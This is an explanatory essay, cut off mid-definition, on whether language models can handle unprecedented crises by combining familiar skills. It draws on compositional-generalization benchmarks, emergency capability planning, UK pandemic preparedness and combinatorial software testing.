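# Compositional generalization as a substitute for training data on unprecedented crises

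## The proposal that known parts can replace missing precedents

Compositional generalization is the ability to correctly handle combinations of familiar parts that a learner never saw together in training. For example, someone who can read a map and row a boat can usually row to a marked island on the first attempt. Philosophers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have argued about this ability since the 1980s, mostly over sentences and toy commands. It also matters to anyone who might use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, in an unprecedented emergency.

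Suppose a coastal country of about twenty million people borders a regional war. Mines and missile fire have closed both of its ports. Attacks on power stations have left its cities with electricity for only a few hours a day, and a respiratory virus unknown two months ago is spreading in the capital. The health ministry asks a language model for a thirty-day plan. It needs to know which hospitals should get the remaining diesel, and whether the government should open relief centres, where people would find food and warmth but could also infect one another. It also needs to know which port the government's envoys should press the warring sides to reopen, and what they can offer in return.

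The case combines a new virus, a war, closed ports and failing power, but the plan calls for established skills. These include estimating an epidemic's growth from early case counts, routing supplies, rationing electricity and negotiating with armed parties. Each is a *part*, meaning a skill or body of knowledge that one can learn and test separately.

### Why the training data cannot contain the case

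A language model gets its abilities from training data. Training adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model predicts that data well. No data is added after a date called the training cutoff, so a crisis that has not happened is missing from the data. One might hope to get around this gap in two ways.

One hope is that the training data already contain the kind of crisis in question, or one that behaves like it. This is called *direct coverage*, and crises similar to the invented case have happened. *The cholera outbreak in Yemen* reports 1,236,028 cases between April 2017 and October 2018, in a country at war whose main seaport had been bombed and then blocked. In Khartoum in 2025, the medical coordinator of MSF (Doctors Without Borders) said that drone attacks on power plants had left water treatment stations without electricity during a cholera outbreak. MSF's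 *El Obeid drone attacks* (2026) reports damage to the main power station of another Sudanese city, with fuel and water running short while cholera spread into the region.

These are real precedents for a cholera epidemic in a war, but only partial ones for the invented case. Cholera is an old disease with a known treatment, and it spreads largely through dirty water, so a power cut does harm by stopping pumps and water treatment works. A respiratory virus spreads through shared air, and a power cut matters because it stops oxygen equipment and drives people into the few heated buildings. A model that copied the Yemeni response would protect the water supply but might well crowd people into relief centres, where the virus would spread.

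The other approach is to create the missing data. Planners and novelists have imagined plagues in wartime, and a developer could generate thousands of such scenarios and train a model on them. But whoever writes a scenario has to decide, for example, how a failing power grid would affect an epidemic, using only what people already know about grids and epidemics. These scenarios may be useful practice, but they are not records of how a real crisis would unfold.

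Machine-learning researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* when it differs from a model's training data, either in its content or in how that content is combined. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes compositional generalization as a strong form of out-of-distribution generalization. The ministry's request differs mostly in how it combines familiar matters.

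### The proposal and its hidden condition

The proposal is that competence in each part, together with an ability to combine parts, can replace the missing examples. Suppose a model can estimate epidemic growth, route supplies, ration power and negotiate, and can reliably combine skills that were never combined in its training data. Then it should produce a sound plan for the invented case, even though that data contained nothing like it.

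A formal version shows what this takes for granted. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, describe a combination as a set of basic elements plus a rule for composing them. A proper test has to meet three requirements:

- no combination in the test occurred in training;
- every basic element in the test did occur in training;
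- every composition rule in the test did occur in training.

In their example, a model is trained on the commands "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", then has to carry out "jump twice and turn left". The training commands contained "jump twice", "turn left" and the word "and".

The proposal depends heavily on the requirement about rules. The designer of a benchmark ensures that the rules are the same in training and test, but nobody does this for a crisis. In the invented case, the rules are how an epidemic, a blockade and a failing power grid affect one another, and the record may not contain them.

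### Old problems, or problems that act on one another

One position holds that every new crisis consists of old problems. A hospital generator needs diesel whether a missile or a storm has brought down the grid, and a convoy needs safe passage whatever it carries. The number of possible combinations also supports this view. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, point out that the number of ways to choose k skills out of N grows roughly as the k-th power of N, so even a training set of reasonable size will omit many combinations. With 100 skills, there are more than 75 million sets of five. A model that could handle only recorded combinations would fail constantly at ordinary work. On this view, unprecedented combinations are normal in everyday tasks as well as in crises.

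Emergency planners have reached a similar idea from experience. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that what a government builds for one scenario rarely generalises well, and that even the most likely scenario seldom happens as predicted. They recommend preparing capabilities that serve many scenarios, each defined as an action applied to a target. The United States has a list of such capabilities, derived from 15 planning scenarios, and Britain assesses 23 response capabilities. In their trial on AI-related crises, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The trial is thin evidence, since they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, but the practice it draws on is much older and broader.

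The opposing position holds that a crisis is unprecedented because of how its problems act on one another. For example, DG ECHO's *Sudan* (2025), a bulletin from the European Commission's humanitarian aid department, reports that attacks on power infrastructure had put 80 percent of the city of Khartoum's water systems out of service, and that the state had more than 7,000 cholera cases in May 2025, almost 400 percent more than in April. The bulletin also mentions that many returnees had arrived, so the water failure was not the only cause. Still, a cholera specialist who treated the water supply as fixed would have forecast the epidemic incorrectly, and an engineer who ranked the substations by the number of households they served might have repaired the wrong one.

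This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on the state of another. Suppose the epidemic alone would kill 1,000 people and the power failure alone 500. If the two together would kill 1,500, there is no interaction in the number of deaths, and adding the two forecasts gives the right total. If together they would kill 4,000, then 2,500 of the deaths appear in neither specialist's forecast. In the invented case, the conditions affect one another. Closed ports determine how long the diesel lasts, the diesel determines how long hospitals can supply oxygen, and the state of the hospitals affects what the envoys will concede for a port.

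British preparations for a pandemic are sometimes cited in support of this position, but they support it only partly. Influenza headed the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues recount that the preparations did not anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Symptomless spread is a property of one part, the virus, so the failure was that planners prepared for the wrong disease. The official review's advice to pay closer attention to interdependencies is more relevant. The trial by Mengesha and colleagues also offers some support. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap would make the whole response fail.

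Defenders of the old-problems view can fairly reply that anyone who knows that water treatment runs on electricity, and that cholera spreads through untreated water, can work out the chain of events in Khartoum without having seen it happen. Many interactions follow from knowledge of the parts in this way. The remaining disagreement is about whether a competent reasoner could derive the interactions that decide the outcome of a crisis beforehand, or whether people discover them only when they occur. Theories of disaster differ on this, and the answer may vary from crisis to crisis.

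### History: from systematic thought to Skill-Mix

The argument about machines and combinations goes back to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the neural networks of the day as models of the mind. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and they called this link between related abilities systematicity. Someone who learned a language from a huge phrase book, by contrast, could know any one line without knowing the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts. A neural network might happen to represent both thoughts about John and the girl, but nothing in its design guaranteed that if it could represent one, it could represent the other.

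Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument also explicitly assumes that a word contributes approximately the same thing to every expression in which it occurs. Idioms are counterexamples, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is not much help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn treated idioms as exceptions in language, no doubt rightly, but their argument does not show whether crises are mostly like ordinary sentences or mostly like idioms.

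For a long time the debate relied largely on thought experiments. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned it into a test called SCAN, which has 20,910 simple commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice", for example, means two left turns, a jump and three steps of walking. Lake and Baroni first trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for such tasks, on a random 80 percent of the commands, and the best network got 99.8 percent of the rest right. They then changed the training set so that "jump" appeared only by itself, never in combination with other words. The best network got 1.2 percent of the withheld combinations right, although it had practised "jump" heavily and had seen "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice".

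The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3 percent accuracy. Lake and Baroni attributed the gap to other commands in the training data, such as "walk left", that also produce a left turn. The networks had therefore seen that action in varied combinations, whereas they had seen jumping only by itself. Adding combined examples of "jump" raised accuracy to 38.3 percent with 8 examples, 77.8 percent with 16 and 88.4 percent with 32. The networks could barely use a part in combination when they had learned it in isolation, but seeing it in a few dozen combinations let them handle most of the others.

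The same two researchers reported a remedy in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). They kept a standard network design but changed the training to meta-learning, in which a network practices on a long series of small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each task gave the network a few examples in a made-up language and then asked it to interpret new combinations. The network gave the exactly correct answer 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for a group of 25 people. For SCAN, the researchers shuffled the meanings of the words from task to task, and the error rate on the "jump" test dropped from 99.27 percent to 0.22 percent.

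However, the error rate was 100 percent on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new task resembles the practised ones, but does not by itself extend to other tasks. This is a problem for the proposal, because an unprecedented crisis is unlikely to resemble the practice tasks.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that is closer than SCAN commands to the open-ended writing people ask of language models. The test draws k skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor or self-serving bias, and one of 100 fairly rare topics. The model must then show all the skills in a text on that topic of at most k − 1 sentences. Given four skills and the topic of duelling, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote of a victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", which supplied both the metaphor and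 the required piece of everyday physics. It went one sentence over the limit, but corrected this when asked to check. GPT-4 earned full marks on 36 percent of combinations with five skills and 29 percent with six. Under the strictest rules, which removed the most common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill outright, the figures were 12 and 8 percent. All these figures somewhat overstate GPT-4's ability, because only the best of three attempts at each combination counted and GPT-4 did the grading, with spot checks by the researchers.

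The strict scores are low, but they are strong evidence that the model was not copying. Yu and colleagues estimated how often each combination would appear in a large training corpus by multiplying the average frequency of the skills, once for each skill, by the frequency of the topic and the number of sentences in the corpus. On average, the corpus would contain at most 0.07 passages for a given topic and set of five skills, and at most 0.001 for a set of six. The model succeeded 12 percent of the time with five skills and 8 percent with six, so more than a third of its correct five-skill texts and nearly all of its six-skill ones had no counterpart in the data. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which the researchers verified only for pairs.

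The Skill-Mix grader gives a point for each skill, and a text that shows every skill, keeps to the topic, makes sense and is short enough succeeds by definition. A crisis plan can fail even when each of its parts is sound, and Skill-Mix scores cannot reveal this difference. For example, a plan with a sound epidemic forecast, fuel schedule and negotiating position can fail because the fuel schedule assumed the use of a port that the negotiators were about to trade away.

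Later work has not settled how far the ability extends. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that had seen each operation only in isolation could use the operations in long sequences if they wrote out their intermediate steps, but not if they gave just the answer. Fu and Liu tested two models on SCAN's longer sequences, and neither scored above 23.4 percent, though at seven and eight billion parameters both are small by current standards.

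### Three questions in one

Talk of a model "generalizing to a new crisis" runs together three questions whose answers can differ.

Whether the model knows the parts is the easiest question to test, since examinations and past cases exist for epidemiology, logistics and the other fields. It is also where a good result is most likely to mislead, because a model can know the parts without being able to combine them. The SCAN networks learned "jump" but mostly failed when new commands combined it with other words.

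SCAN and Skill-Mix are the right sort of evidence on whether a model can combine the parts it knows, because they hold the parts fixed and vary the combination. In the invented case, a model that can combine them will notice that the single large distribution point a supply planner would choose would also create the gathering an epidemiologist would most want to avoid, and will look for a plan that serves both.

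Whether the parts determine the whole depends on the crisis, so a model's score on a combination test cannot settle it. Suppose the warring sides would open a port to a neutral country but not to an infected one, for fear of the virus reaching their own troops. Epidemiology and the general theory of negotiation may not be enough to predict the number of cases at which they would change their minds. A model that knew every part and combined them perfectly would still have to guess that number or find it out.

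The proposal needs a favourable answer to all three questions. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model in such a crisis can work in the following order, starting with the crisis itself, because an unfavourable answer there makes good test scores irrelevant.

1. Divide the crisis into parts that one can examine separately, and check the model on each.
2. Count how many pairs, triples and larger sets of the crisis's conditions already occur together in the record.
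3. Find the interactions, and ask of each one whether knowledge of the parts is enough to predict it.
4. Test whether the model can combine skills that it did not meet together in training.
5. Test it on whole crises that are new to it, including real ones that began after its training cutoff.
6. Check its conduct as well as its competence: whether it still respects limits on its authority, and admits what it does not know, when the situation is unlike anything in its training.

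## Dividing a crisis into parts and counting the combinations on record

A government can take the first two steps of the judgment before it tests any model. It first divides the crisis into parts, then finds out which of the crisis's conditions have already occurred together. Emergency planners have a method for the first step, and software testers have one that helps with the second.

### Preparing functions instead of plans

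In *capability-based planning*, officials develop capabilities that many emergencies require, such as searching collapsed buildings, instead of writing a separate plan for each emergency. The US Department of Homeland Security adopted the method from the military after the September 2001 attacks. According to Mayer and Carafano's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process* (2007), officials wrote 15 scenarios, which they did not intend as forecasts. They then listed the tasks that responders would have to perform and used the tasks common to several scenarios to draw up a Target Capabilities List. They hoped the same capabilities would serve in a wide range of other catastrophes. The proposal depends on a language model's skills transferring in much the same way.

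A list made this way contains only what some scenario called for. Twelve of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism, four of them chemical attacks, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list towards terrorism, and that scenarios from the mid-2000s continued to shape it long after the threats had changed. The skew matters little for functions that are useful in many kinds of crisis, such as adding hospital beds, which may be needed whether patients have anthrax or influenza. But none of the 15 scenarios had a war on American soil as its main event, so none obviously called for a skill like bargaining with two armies over a port, which the health ministry in the invented case needs.

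Planners have also tried combining disasters. In the months before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the White House's Homeland Security Council launched a series of cabinet-level exercises. According to Mayer and Carafano, these showed that the country could not cope with two nearly simultaneous nuclear explosions followed by a Category 5 hurricane on the East Coast and a magnitude 8 earthquake on the West Coast. One senior official called the scenarios the "Book of Revelations". Mayer and Carafano thought the lessons were either obvious or too expensive to act on, such as needing 20,000 hospital beds for burn victims. Mayer had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, which ran competing exercises, but the complaint seems fair. Planners will miss interactions if they study one disaster at a time, but if they combine disasters arbitrarily, they may learn only that enough disasters at once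 would overwhelm anyone.

### The British influenza plan

British officials had one plan for a pandemic and expected to adapt it. The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* set out a worst case in which half the population fell ill and up to 2.5 percent of those people died. It said the plans could also be adapted for a disease such as SARS, which spread internationally in 2002 and 2003. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in 2024, the thinking was "ready for flu, ready for anything". When COVID-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown for which it had no guidelines.

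The 2011 strategy mentions that people with few or no symptoms might pass influenza on, so symptomless spread, which Mengesha and colleagues blame for the failure, cannot fully explain it. The strategy was wrong about other features of the disease. In February 2020 the secretariat of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, compared the influenza assumptions with early estimates for the new virus in *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV* (2020). Planners had expected symptoms to appear one to three days after infection, but the estimate for the new virus was five days on average and up to 14. They had expected adults to stay infectious for up to five days from their first symptoms, but the new estimate was around two weeks. They had expected most influenza patients to be back to normal in seven to ten days, but the new illness had a median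 length of 15 to 18 days.

Officials had also left a gap in the combinations they considered. Their 2019 risk assessment included an influenza pandemic with 820,000 deaths and an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza with 200 deaths, which contact tracing would bring under control. The disease could be influenza or something else, and the outbreak could be limited or reach pandemic scale, which makes four combinations. Britain had preparations for seasonal influenza and for an influenza pandemic, and a scenario for a limited outbreak of another disease. It had nothing for a pandemic of another disease, which is what COVID-19 was. Public health teams knew how to trace contacts, and influenza planners were used to thinking about more than 30 million patients, but nobody had prepared to trace contacts on that scale. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the two kinds of planning had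 stayed separate, and that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable after SARS and a related disease, MERS.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that preparing for influenza was a smaller error than the strategy's "flawed doctrine" of coping with a pandemic's casualties instead of preventing them. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy since 2018 and had reason to blame a doctrine that predated his appointment. But independent scientists made similar points. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, one scientist called the plans as unfit for influenza as for other viruses, and the statistician Thomas House said that "we prepared for flu not COVID" made little sense as a summary. The two explanations are compatible. The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, and planners who believe that have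 no reason to ask for mass contact tracing. Anyone who draws up a list of parts should therefore also write down the assumptions behind it, because a false assumption can keep a necessary part off the list.

The UK government replaced the strategy in March 2026. In *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), it calls for flexible capabilities, meaning equipment, skilled people and infrastructure, that cover five routes of infection: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. Some of these capabilities serve all five routes, and others only one. Officials also held a national exercise, Pegasus, with a deliberately unfamiliar scenario. A companion paper for England (UK government, 2026) reports that the exercise revealed a need for clearer decision-making roles, particularly at local level. Coordination therefore belongs on the list of parts. A ministry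 that tested a model on epidemiology, logistics and negotiation could easily forget to check whether it could identify who has the authority to move diesel from a waterworks to a hospital.

### A grid of scenarios and capabilities

Governments may not have time to write more scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who ran the British secretariat responsible for emergency planning, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. The August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues offers a way to choose a few scenarios that differ as much as possible.

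The researchers considered four classes of AI-related crisis: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no conditions. For loss of control, these were whether access to the technology was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself repeatedly. They looked for a scenario for each of the eight possible combinations, however unlikely, and preferred more severe scenarios when several fitted. This would make 32 scenarios across the four classes, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations probably had no scenario.

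Each capability pairs a function with a target. For instance, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off an AI system already in use. This format keeps a planner from listing something as vague as "respond to the epidemic". In the invented case, it would produce entries like "forecast: hospital admissions" and "ration: diesel", which someone can examine one at a time.

A rater answered three yes-or-no questions about each pairing of a capability with a scenario. Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists? The rater then scored the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The researchers rated the 13 capabilities in their trial themselves.

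The most demanding loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, the biological scenarios needed few, and one scenario about a race to build advanced AI had no indispensable capability. The count varied about as much within a class of crisis as between classes. If that result holds in a larger trial, a government will not be able to tell from the type of crisis how many capabilities it will need.

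Two of the rating rules limit what the grid can show. A capability counts as necessary even if its only role is to make another one possible, so a count of 12 necessary capabilities may overstate the number of separate requirements. Raters also judged each capability as though those it depended on were missing and those that depended on it were in place. This second rule makes ratings easier to compare, but the grid cannot record when two capabilities interfere with each other, as a relief centre and a distancing policy do in an epidemic.

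### The odds that every part succeeds

Nobody has measured how often any of these capabilities would work, but a response that needs all 12 is less likely to succeed than any one of them. If n parts must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole response succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 12 parts at 95 percent each, this is 0.95¹² = 0.54, so a model that did very well on 12 separate tests could still fail almost half the time at a task that needed all 12 skills. At 99 percent each, the whole response succeeds 89 percent of the time. For it to succeed 95 percent of the time, each part would have to reach about 99.6 percent.

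The parts are not independent when a single cause can affect several of them. A power cut can stop both the laboratory that counts cases and the pumps that fuel the lorries. If one language model handles every part, a single error, such as treating a closed port as open, can spoil the fuel schedule, the food deliveries and the negotiating position together. With twelve parts that each succeed 95 percent of the time, the whole succeeds 95 percent of the time if all the failures coincide, and 40 percent if none do, because the failures then take up 12 × 5 = 60 percent of cases. The figure of 54 percent for independent parts lies between these limits. Shared causes usually raise the success rate towards the upper limit, but they also make backups less useful, because whatever disables a part may also disable its replacement.

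More seriously, success rates measured in ordinary conditions may not hold in a crisis. If bad data and broken communications reduced each part's success rate from 95 to 85 percent, the chance that all 12 succeeded would drop to 14 percent, even if the parts still succeeded or failed independently.

People can also notice a failure and repair it, and responders often do this by improvising. If each part succeeds 95 percent of the time and gets a second, independent attempt when it fails, its success rate rises to 99.75 percent and that of the whole to 97 percent. Somebody has to notice the failure in time to try again, so a model's ability to detect its own errors may matter more than a few extra points on any one test.

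### How software testers choose combinations

Software testers also face far more combinations than they can try. A device with 20 settings, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations, and most budgets allow for a few hundred tests. In *combinatorial testing*, the tester aims to include every small combination of values, such as every pair, in at least one test. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when someone sets the power to high and the timer to 20 minutes. Two conditions are enough to trigger the failure, so a set of tests containing every pair of values will expose it.

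How large the combinations need to be depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have caught 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. The maximum for each system studied was between four and six. NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* attributes most failures to one or two factors, and progressively fewer to three or more.

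The medical-device evidence may undercount failures that need many conditions, a weakness that matters for crises. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices had enough detail to count the conditions. Failures that need many conditions are hard to reproduce, so they may well be more common among the other 233. The browser and server figures probably overstate the number of conditions needed, because the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary of six studies, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

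The method is practical because each test covers many combinations at once. The device with 20 settings has 48,450,000 four-way combinations of values, but a single test covers 4,845 of them. Ten thousand tests would therefore cover them all if no two shared a combination, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that 20,000 might be enough in practice.

### The count for twelve conditions

The same division gives a rough idea of how much history a planner would need. Suppose there are 12 possible crisis conditions: war, a new disease, closed ports, failing power, a fuel shortage, flood, earthquake, drought, mass displacement, a currency collapse, a cyberattack and a disputed government. Suppose each past crisis had exactly five of them. There are 66 possible pairs of conditions, and each crisis contains 10, so a planner would need at least seven crises to see every pair.

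| Size of set | Possible sets among 12 conditions | Sets within one crisis | Fewest crises, by simple division | Fewest crises, by a stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 66 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Three | 220 | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| Four | 495 | 5 | 99 | 113 |
| Five | 792 | 1 | 792 | 792 |

The simple division gives lower bounds because it assumes that crises hardly ever repeat a combination. Seven crises are too few to cover every pair. War must appear with each of the 11 other conditions, but a crisis that includes war has room for only four of them, so war must appear in at least three crises. The same is true of every condition, which makes 12 × 3 = 36 appearances, and at five per crisis they require eight crises. Similar reasoning gives the other figures in the last column, which are still minimums.

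If each crisis drew its five conditions at random, some combinations would repeat, so seven crises would include about 68 percent of the pairs on average, and it would take 29 to include 99 percent. Even 792 random crises would include only 63 percent of the sets of five. Real crises repeat combinations more often than random ones would, since wars repeatedly bring displacement and fuel shortages, so the rarer combinations remain unseen for longer.

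Whether the historical record has enough examples therefore depends mostly on how many conditions must combine to cause the failures that matter. If two are enough, a few dozen well-documented crises might supply most of the necessary examples. If these failures require four or five conditions, as the worst software failures did, no realistic historical record will contain every combination, and a model will have to infer the missing ones from what it knows about the individual conditions.

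### Why crises are harder to count than software

No one has counted how many conditions combine to cause disasters, as Kuhn and colleagues did for software failures, so the limit of four to six conditions is only suggestive for crises. It is somewhat encouraging that spectacular failures can have simple triggers. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because it flew with a greater horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, and the software could not convert the number. That single condition was familiar, but its strength was not, and the count for 12 conditions ignores strength.

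Crisis conditions vary in degree, so a planner has to decide where one degree ends and the next begins. Testers similarly sort a continuous quantity into classes and assume that all values in a class have the same effect. The British planners had in effect put outbreaks of new diseases into one class, in which 200 people would die and contact tracing would work. If each of the 12 conditions can be either mild or severe when it occurs, the number of pairs rises from 66 to 264, which takes at least 27 crises to cover, and the number of sets of five rises from 792 to 25,344.

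The order and timing of the conditions add more combinations. Hospitals will still have supplies if a virus arrives before the ports close, but may have run out if it arrives two months later. Counting the order in which the conditions began, but not their degree, doubles the pairs to 132 and raises the sets of five to 95,040, because five conditions can begin in 120 different orders. Kuhn and colleagues exclude software that depends on complex sequences of events from their conclusion, and mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, whose critical processes locked up after such a sequence. Many crises probably depend on complex sequences of events too.

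When a test with five unusual settings fails, the tester can restore them to normal one at a time to find out which ones mattered. A historian cannot rerun a crisis to do the same. One condition can also hide the effects of others, so a combination may be on record without anyone having learned what it does. For example, if a curfew kept people away from relief centres during an epidemic, the record would include both the epidemic and the relief centres but not the effect of crowding.

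The choice of parts affects the answer as much as the history does. The invented crisis has the first five conditions on the list: war, a new disease, closed ports, failing power and a fuel shortage. During its cholera epidemic, Yemen had a war and a closed port. When its power station was attacked, El Obeid had a war, failing power and a fuel shortage. These two cases cover four of the ten pairs and one of the ten triples. If the planner changes "a new disease" to "an epidemic", the cholera in both places counts too, and the cases cover eight pairs and five triples. The increase comes entirely from the new label, which hides the difference in how cholera and the invented disease spread.

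Unexecuted code can warn software testers that they have divided a program's inputs badly. According to NIST, if a test set contains all the required combinations but leaves some branches of the program unexecuted, the tester should revise the list of inputs and values. Planners can't run this check on a crisis, because it has no source code. The nearest substitute is to ask people from different fields to divide the same crisis independently, then see where their lists differ. An infectious-disease specialist would object to putting cholera and a respiratory virus under one label, while a logistician might not notice the problem.

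A model may not have learned a combination even if it appears in text. A passing mention of an epidemic during a blackout may leave out what happened to the oxygen supply. The number of examples can also matter, as it did for "jump" in Lake and Baroni's experiment. Yet in Skill-Mix, GPT-4 combined skills that had probably never occurred together in its training data. The count therefore can't establish whether a model will produce a sound plan, and its gaps are most useful for deciding what to ask. In the invented case, neither Yemen nor El Obeid shows closed ports together with failing power, so the ministry should ask the model how long the hospitals could make oxygen if both lasted a month, and have an engineer check the answer.

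## The conditions under which knowing the parts is enough

The health ministry in the invented case has records of port closures and of power failures, but none of both together. Suppose monthly damage, in arbitrary units, is 10 with neither, 30 with port closures alone and 25 with power failures alone. So port closures add 20 and power failures add 15. If the effects are additive, a month with both will have damage of 10 + 20 + 15 = 45.

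They may also interact. Let a be 1 if the ports are closed and 0 if they are open, and let b be 1 if the power is failing and 0 if it is not. Then

damage = 10 + 20a + 15b + c × a × b

The last term is zero unless both conditions hold, so records of one condition at a time contain no information about c, however many there are. A single month with both would reveal it. If the damage that month came to 70, c would be 25. (Other things vary from month to month, so in practice the ministry would want several such months.)

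The effects might multiply instead of adding. Closed ports multiply the damage by 3 and failing power multiplies it by 2.5, so if the effects multiply, the two together give 75 rather than 45. Records of each condition alone fit both rules equally well. The ministry has to find the right rule from records of both conditions together, or from an understanding of how ports and power stations work.

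Some learning methods have a built-in rule for combining parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied kernel models, which are simpler than neural networks and predict by comparing a new case with past ones. When such a model represents each component separately, it can only add up the values it has assigned to combinations seen in training. If it had seen only single conditions, it would predict 45 regardless of the true value.

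### How many unknowns there are

The number of unknowns depends on which interactions are possible. This table gives that number for the 12 yes-or-no conditions in the earlier count and for the five in the invented case.

| Effects allowed | Unknowns with 12 conditions | Unknowns with 5 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Single conditions only | 13 | 6 |
| Singles and pairs | 79 | 16 |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 299 | 26 |
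| No restriction | 4,096 | 32 |

The first row has one unknown for each condition and one for the damage in normal times. The last row has as many unknowns as combinations, so a planner can predict the damage from a combination only if they have already seen that combination.

The damage from unseen combinations of conditions is predictable if conditions interact only in pairs. With 12 conditions, 79 records are then enough: one of normal times, 12 of single conditions and 66 of pairs. These records determine the damage for the other 4,017 combinations, including a war combined with a new disease, closed ports, failing power and a fuel shortage. Known parts can therefore replace missing precedents, provided that the effects of pairs are also known.

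It takes at least nine crises of five conditions each to include every pair of the 12 conditions, one more than the lower bound of eight in the earlier count. Even nine would not be enough to work out the effects, because each crisis supplies only one damage total, and nine totals cannot determine 79 unknowns. Investigators can learn more from a crisis by tracing individual deaths to their causes, so a few well-studied crises may be more useful than many for which only the total is known.

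### Why Simon expected weak links between parts

The best-known reason to expect few strong interactions comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the elements within each part affect one another much more than the parts do. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If temperatures differ at first, they even out within hours among the cubicles in a room but take days to even out between rooms.

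Someone predicting the temperature of a cubicle over the next hour can therefore ignore the other rooms. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures. Simon concluded more generally that the parts of such a system are roughly independent in the short run, and in the long run depend only on one another's aggregate behavior.

Simon expected these systems to be common because they are easier to build, and illustrated this with two watchmakers. Each makes watches of 1,000 pieces, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker stops to answer the telephone. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. With a 1 percent chance of interruption at each step, Hora completes about nine units in every ten attempts, while Tempus completes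 about one watch in 23,000. Evolution should favour wholes made of stable parts for the same reason.

In the invented case, a hospital with ten days of diesel is nearly independent of the port for ten days. After that it depends on the port, mostly through the total number of litres that arrive. The ministry wants a thirty-day plan, so it can't treat the two as separate. A planner can check near-decomposability for each link by comparing the length of the plan with how long the stocks will last.

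Social systems may not divide as neatly as watches. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on Simon's ideas, gives the example of a business lobby that influences both a government's policies and a healthcare system's strategy without being part of either. An army in the invented case could do something similar by blocking a port, seizing diesel and spreading the virus through its camps. The watchmaker argument also explains only why systems have parts, and does not guarantee that the links between those parts will stay weak once the stocks run out.

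### A theorem about limited interaction

Machine-learning researchers have since proved results about how weak the links must be. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) proved the most general of those considered here in *Interaction Asymmetry*. They consider a *generator*, a function f that turns a hidden description z into something observable. For example, the description might list the position, size and colour of each object in a scene, and the generator would draw the picture. They call the group of numbers that describes one object a *concept*.

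They define interaction through derivatives. The derivative of f with respect to one number in the description is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes. A *cross-derivative* involves two or more of the numbers, and shows whether changing one alters the effect of another. For two concepts, with zᵢ from the first and zⱼ from the second, the definitions are as follows:

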